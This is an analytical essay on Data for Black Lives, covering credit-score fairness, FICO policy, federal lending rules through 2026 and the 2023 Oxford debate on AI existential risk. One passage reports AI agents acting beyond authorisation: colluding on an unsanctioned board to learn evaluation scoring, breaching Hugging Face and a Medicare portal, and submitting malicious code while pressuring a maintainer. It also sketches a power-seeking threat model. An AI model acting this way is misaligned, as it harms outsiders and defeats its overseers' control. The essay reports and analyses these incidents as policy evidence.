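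The researchers tested the scores for bias in two ways, with opposite results. The calibration test compares people with the same score. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black people and 47 percent of white people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years, so by this test the scores were too generous to Black borrowers as a group. The balance test compares people who turned out to repay equally well. It found the scores unfair to Black borrowers, because among those with no such delinquency in the next four years, Black people's scores had been 71 points lower on average than white people's. Even among people with no late payments at all between 1997 and 2020, Black people's 2012 scores were about 13 points lower.

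A score can pass one test and fail the other. In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 borrowers each. In both groups, 90 percent of borrowers with high scores and 50 percent of those with low scores repay their loans.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 800 | 400 |
| High score and repay | 720 | 360 |
| Low score | 200 | 600 |
| Low score and repay | 100 | 300 |
| Repay in total | 820 | 660 |

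The score passes the calibration test because it means the same thing in both groups. But only 12 percent of the people who repaid in Group A had low scores, compared with 45 percent in Group B. If the groups repay at different rates, no formula can pass both tests unless it predicts repayment perfectly.

By age 25, more than 69 percent of Black people already had a payment at least 90 days late on their record, compared with 31 percent of white people. More than a decade of income data explained only 30 percent of the racial gap in repayment, and adding measures of wealth left it unchanged. Where people grew up mattered more. Children who spent longer in counties where others repaid their debts were more likely to repay their own, and they tended to follow the pattern among people of their own race.

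The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy nonprofit, emphasizes other causes. Its *Alternative Data & Algorithms* attributes the disparities in scores to factors including the racial wealth gap, decades of redlining and housing segregation. The findings of Bakker and colleagues weaken the explanation based on people's own wealth but fit better with segregation, which helps determine where children grow up.

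Milner is right that the gap is large and that many Black borrowers who would repay get lower scores than comparable white borrowers, but the evidence does not support her suggestion that a hidden use of race causes the gap. The researchers found similar results on bias with other scoring methods, which suggests that the problem lies more in the credit files than in one company's formula. If lenders replaced FICO with another model built on the same files, most of the gap would probably remain.

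### What lenders would use instead

At the White House, Milner said that she wanted abolishing FICO to help people get the money to buy homes or start businesses, not to deny it to them. Her proposal for a public registry only partly explains how lenders would choose borrowers. The registry would replace the credit bureaus, which hold the files, but someone would still have to judge applicants from those files, and Milner gave no details on how the registry would rate people.

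Public ownership could still help if it led to an open formula, easier correction of errors and limits on who may use the data. But it would also give the government a file on every borrower's debts, which is a problem for a group so worried about government surveillance.

Chopra preferred to improve the score. In *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra at the FinRegLab AI Conference*, he complained that conventional scores penalize people without credit histories, are opaque, and don't predict repayment well enough. He also accused FICO of price gouging. He suggested an open-source AI model that lenders and investors could share and pay for together, and whose main inputs would be public.

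His model and Milner's registry could work together, since both would weaken private companies' control over credit data and scoring. The transparency he wants would let people check whether a model uses stand-ins for race. But the better prediction he also wants could widen the racial gap in scores, because existing scores understate the difference in delinquency between Black and white borrowers. Some individuals would still gain, particularly reliable borrowers with little in their credit files.

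If the government abolished FICO without replacing it, many large lenders could rely on their own scoring models, which Chopra said they already use. Others might rely more on personal judgment, which has a poor record. According to Convergence's *The Corporations Grading Your Every Financial Move, with Tamara K. Nopper*, lenders once made decisions largely on gut feeling. The Retail Credit Company in Atlanta collected information on people's race, character, politics and sex lives.

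According to The Emancipator, an online magazine on racial justice, FICO's co-founder Bill Fair defended credit scoring by arguing that if it made racial inequality worse, the cause would at least be objective risk and not prejudice. This is a good argument against returning to the old files, but a weaker reply to Milner's objection that past racism helped create the differences in risk.

Lawmakers could also ban some uses of credit data and keep others. According to CDIA, the trade association for credit reporting companies, a 2024 NCLC report proposed banning the use of credit information in rental housing and insurance. CDIA dismissed the report as mostly repackaged old ideas. Such a ban would address part of Milner's complaint, because she objects to the use of scores by landlords and insurers as well as by lenders. Banks could still assess whether people will repay loans, while landlords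 could look at income and rent payments.

### Federal rules in late 2026

The federal government has since retreated from the reforms under consideration in 2023. The Blueprint was never binding, so the next administration could ignore it without repealing anything. It remains online on the archived Biden White House website.

The CFPB formally proposed its data broker rule in December 2024 and withdrew it on May 15, 2025, under the new administration. In *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), the bureau gave several reasons, including changed policy objectives and doubts about its legal authority. EPIC (2025), a privacy organization, condemned the withdrawal.

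The bureau then weakened the rules against discrimination in lending. A rule issued on April 22, 2026 removed the "effects test" from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The test had allowed disparate-impact claims, which challenge unintended discriminatory effects. The rule also bars lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs, which many lenders had used to reach underserved groups.

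NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the effects test to 1977 and links its removal to an April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact rules across the government. The FTC has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Milner's remark about suing an algorithm was an overstatement in 2023, but the new rule makes it more accurate.

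The courts may still reverse the change. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a suit by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers on October 29. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The AI Civil Rights Act, a bill in Congress that has not become law, would make several of the Blueprint's ideas binding. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced it on December 2, 2025, as Government Executive (2025) reported, during a fight over whether Congress should block states from regulating AI. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Civil Rights Act*, the bill would ban AI-driven discrimination in areas such as housing, jobs and credit. It would also require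 independent audits of high-impact systems before and after companies put them into use, and let individuals, states and federal regulators enforce it.

The AI Civil Rights Act's audit and transparency requirements resemble some of the demands in the 2021 report with Demos. *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, names dozens of endorsers, including the Brennan Center and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The list includes Color of Change, a racial justice organization, but not Data for Black Lives, Demos, AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League or Data & Society. In *Senator Markey's AI Civil Rights Act Endorser Quotes*, Color of Change's interim director, Portia Allen-Kyle, praised the bill for making companies test for racial bias, fix what they find and submit to audits. Audits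 alone might not meet the test that Milner borrows from Critical Resistance.

Members of Congress have also proposed three major measures on frontier AI (the most capable models): the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would let the government block dangerous models, and none has become law.

As of July 2026, the Data for Black Lives index listed no position on the AI Civil Rights Act, the withdrawal of the data broker rule, the new lending rule or any frontier AI bill. But the group rarely updates the index, so it is a poor guide to the group's views, especially on measures proposed later in the year.

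## The 2023 Oxford Union debate on AI as an existential threat

On October 19, 2023, two months after she told White House officials to abolish FICO, Milner spoke at the Oxford Union, a student debating society independent of the university. She opposed the motion that AI is an existential threat, meaning a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. According to Data for Black Lives' *Oxford Union Debate* (2023), she argued that a rogue AI is a smaller threat than "the current concentration of artificial intelligence technologies into the hands of a few."

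### The speakers and the group's account

*Tom Hanks, Nancy Pelosi, and Aitch to speak at the Oxford Union* (2023), a preview of the term in the student newspaper Cherwell, announced a debate on AI and listed Max Tegmark among the term's debaters. An undated machine transcript published by Sozai, a transcription service, gives more names but garbles them. It appears to record the first speech against the motion.

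The speaker introduced four opponents. Two were students, one of them apparently Sultan Kokhar, whom Cherwell's *Oxford Union believes populism is a threat to democracy* identifies as a Union committee member. The other two were Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks.

This first speech had little in common with Milner's. The speaker called AI one of humanity's greatest inventions and said it could catch fatal diseases early and make driving safer. The speaker also cited Siri and Amazon's recommendations as evidence that AI was already a familiar part of life. Milner, who had spent years criticizing Amazon, was on the same side. Members could therefore vote against the motion because they welcomed technology companies' work or because they feared it.

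Her argument also fits the motion awkwardly, because someone who considers control of AI by a few people the biggest existential threat could reasonably vote that AI is one. The group says it learned only a week before the debate which side Milner would take, which may explain the mismatch. On its page, the group promised a video, but no vote count or recording of her speech seems to be publicly available.

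That page also wrongly places Tegmark and Tallinn at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research center that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and directed. They co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. Thousands of people signed the letter. Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The error matters because the group uses the affiliation to tie its opponents to Bostrom, who was on the Future of Life Institute's advisory board but did not run the institute.

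### "No Humans Involved"

Milner's group, Data for Black Lives, had made a related argument a year earlier, before ChatGPT made extinction a common topic in the news. The group's *Dispatch* dates its essay "No Humans Involved" to September 13, 2022. According to the *Dispatch* summary, the battle over AI is about stopping people from using it "to define who is human and who is not", rather than stopping technology from becoming human.

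The Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter used the same title for a 1992 essay. She took the phrase from reports that Los Angeles justice officials used the abbreviation "N.H.I." for cases involving young, jobless Black men. The officials treated those men as less than human without using software, but software could let an institution apply such a category to many more people and present the result as neutral. For instance, a gang database can mark someone as a threat before an officer has met them.

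The essay's thesis is a good reply to people who worry mainly about whether machines will become conscious, but a weaker one to Tegmark and Tallinn, because a system could escape its operators' control without being human or resembling one. A program that copies itself to other computers and resists deletion would be dangerous whether or not it was conscious.

### Rogue AI and the power of a few

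The case for worrying about rogue AI starts with how companies train AI models. Engineers reward outputs that score well, and a model can learn to score well without adopting the goal they had in mind. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might try to get them. If it were also better than people at hacking, persuasion and research, people might not get a second chance to correct it.

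In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI is an existential threat. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports Yudkowsky's view that people have usually been too afraid of sounding alarmist. In the podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares argues that the United States, China and other countries should act together to stop superintelligent AI.

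Milner's opponents had to rely heavily on forecasts in 2023, but by late 2026 they could point to real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

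The same month, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and they reported no resulting harm. The institute replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

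These agents did things their operators had not authorized and harmed or targeted outsiders. This is strong evidence that loss of control can happen, but not that it will end in extinction. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR judged that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, which gives little reassurance about later models.

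The incidents also support Milner's complaint about concentrated power. In June 2026 an agent from OpenAI, a private company, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

Whether concentrated power is the larger danger depends on what Milner meant by "existential". There is ample evidence, including the cases in her report with Demos, that powerful institutions already use software to harm people. Concentrated power would be an existential threat in the usual sense only if it became permanent. A government or company with loyal AI systems might be able to make its power permanent, since it would no longer need soldiers, police or workers who could refuse orders.

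Bostrom took this possibility seriously. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* listed a repressive world government among the dangers. Three weeks after the Oxford debate, he discussed both extinction and government surveillance in the UnHerd interview *How AI will lead to tyranny* (2023). Milner's warning is therefore closer to her opponents' tradition than the group's account suggests.

The two dangers still need different remedies. Suppose a company has an AI system that sometimes ignores instructions. Transferring the system to a community trust would change who benefits from it, but would not make it obey. If researchers instead made the system perfectly obedient and the company kept it, the company's power over everyone else could grow. Fixing one problem could leave the other untouched or make it worse, so neither side's concern can substitute for the other's.

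Nobody has a reliable way to compare the probabilities. Milner's claim about which danger has done more harm so far is well supported. But her claim about the biggest existential threat is also a forecast, and the group's summary includes no evidence that it is more likely to come true than the one she rejected.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Data for Black Lives called existential-threat thinking a harmful school of thought "masking as an agenda to address 'AI harms.'" Others in AI ethics share its worry that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Sarah Myers West, then leading the AI Now Institute, joined the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Émile P. Torres in the institute's program on this question, *The AI apocalypse*.

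Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried people were about different risks.

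Participants generally worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of concern and worrying about extinction leaves less for present harms.

Public opinion in 2026 fits the finding. Mollenkamp and Amistoso cite a poll in which about 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, and they describe data centers as an emerging issue in the midterm elections. A single poll cannot show what people would have thought without the debate about extinction.

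The experiments don't settle whether extinction warnings distract governments, because ministers have limited time, while survey respondents can worry about several risks at once. In late October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organizations and individuals wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that the summit was closed to the communities and workers most affected by AI and focused too heavily on remote existential risks.

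On the day they published the letter, President Biden signed an executive order that addressed both sets of concerns. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results, and it told agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as housing and public benefits. Officials can evidently work on both problems at once. But the British letter was about who gets to take part in policy discussions, and a policy can cover both subjects even if affected people are excluded from those discussions.

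### Bostrom and the origins of the idea

Milner's third argument was about the history of the term "existential threat". Data for Black Lives said she had exposed how this framing depends on the work of Bostrom, whom it called "an open racist" and a torchbearer of modern eugenics. Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, and governments have used it to justify forced sterilization and murder.

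The charge of racism has a basis in an email that Bostrom sent to a mailing list in 1996, in which he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. In January 2023 he published the email with an apology, calling the email disgusting and saying it did not represent his views, then or now. He said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, though he favored giving parents wide choice over genetic screening. He declined to take a position on whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, which he said was outside his expertise. Many critics found the apology inadequate, partly because he did not take a position on that question.

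Oxford investigated and, according to Bostrom's website, told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist or believe that he held racist views, and that it considered his apology sincere. Data for Black Lives called him an "open racist" after that finding and did not mention it. The phrase is a poor description of someone who had publicly renounced the email, although people may still reasonably judge the email and the apology for themselves. Data for Black Lives also says that the eugenics movement began at Oxford in the early 19th century, but Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, and the British movement was based mainly in London.

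A more careful version of the argument is about a set of ideas rather than one man. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* summarizes 2024 work by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres, who traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to seven connected ideologies. AGI has no agreed definition, but the term usually means a system that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies inherited eugenic ideas about improving humanity, and that the ideologies' influence helps explain why some people pursue AGI and others fear it.

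Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the history, that history cannot show that AI systems are controllable. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent will attack a software project has to study the agent. The fear also has older sources. In 1951, more than two decades before Bostrom was born, Alan Turing suggested that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about giving a machine a purpose that does not match what people really want.

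The origins matter more to the question of priorities. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom took 10<sup>16</sup> future lives as a conservative estimate of what humanity could lose. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation:

10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>

This arithmetic makes almost any harm to people alive today look small next to a tiny change in the odds of extinction. A movement for Black communities has good reason to distrust it, because it could excuse neglecting nearly anyone. But the case for AI safety doesn't depend on it. A 1 percent chance of killing the roughly 8 billion people now alive, Black people included, amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

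### Where the two sides agree

The pause letter, which the group held against Tegmark and Tallinn, helps show how far apart the sides are. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called for outside auditing, liability for harm caused by AI, and new regulators. Its warning against leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders" is one Milner could also have made.

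Gebru and three of her co-authors on an earlier paper about language models still rejected the letter within days. They objected that it focused on hypothetical risks and neglected exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power. They wanted rules that forced companies to be transparent and held them responsible for their products. Both camps asked for regulation, but to address different harms.

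| Measure | AI safety's usual emphasis | Data for Black Lives' usual emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Can the model evade control or help someone carry out an attack? | Whom does the system harm, and should anyone use it? |
| Liability | Damage from accidents, misuse or autonomous actions | Discrimination and other harm to the people a system judges |
| Limits on companies | Pauses or conditions on training the most capable models | Bans on some uses, and democratic control of data |

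A well-written law could address both kinds of harm. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging inadequate safeguards. The principle that a company must pay when its system foreseeably hurts outsiders would also help someone wrongly denied a home or a job, although they would need different evidence.

Unlike many reformers, both Data for Black Lives and supporters of a pause are willing to say that an institution should not build or use a system at all. The coalition in Minnesota stopped a risk score before officials began using it, and Soares wants governments to stop superintelligence before a company creates it. The coalition had to win over local officials in and around one city, while Soares would need rival countries to reach an agreement and some way to check that they kept it.

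Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics rarely work together. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve major machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 percent of collaborations were within a single field. About 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields, so the connection depends on a small number of people. Co-authorship is only a partial measure, since advocates can support the same bill without writing a paper together, but it suggests that the split at Oxford extends well beyond the debate.

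### Putting AI in the hands of those who need it

Milner proposed putting AI in the hands of those who need it most, rather than leaving a few to control it. Her wording adapts the demand she had made about data in *Abolish Big Data*. She told Hopkinson that people close to a social problem could use these tools to solve it, and spoke of a need to "reclaim and reverse engineer" technology. She said about half of the group's audience works in AI.

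She had connected this to inequality in the United States a few days before the debate. According to Data for Black Lives' *Apartheid Is an Algorithm* (2023), she told a technology conference in Milwaukee that the country could not lead the world in AI until it reconciled "the two Americas", one prosperous and one excluded. She was not asking people to give up on AI, and the group praised a local Black technology leader at the same event.

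Data for Black Lives' *D4BL III* describes plans for a 2024 conference in Miami with more than 40 speakers and an ambition to use "the most advanced technologies known to humankind" for everyone's benefit. It presents Miami as a place where Black communities were already dealing with climate change, migration and insecure housing. The program included sessions called "AI for Liberation" and "Reparations AI," and one on ending data weapons. The titles suggest that the group still wanted to build some systems while abolishing others, but they don't amount to a policy on who should own a model or how its owners should govern it.

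Meeting Milner's demand would take more than access. A tenants' group can use a commercial chatbot to draft a complaint or analyze eviction records, but the company that runs it can change the price, the rules or the model. Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, would give the group more independence. They would also worry many AI safety advocates, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. A public body or community trust could instead run a model under local rules and keep the weights private, but it would need money, computers and skilled staff. The data trust that Milner proposed in 2018 never reached the stage where it needed these resources.
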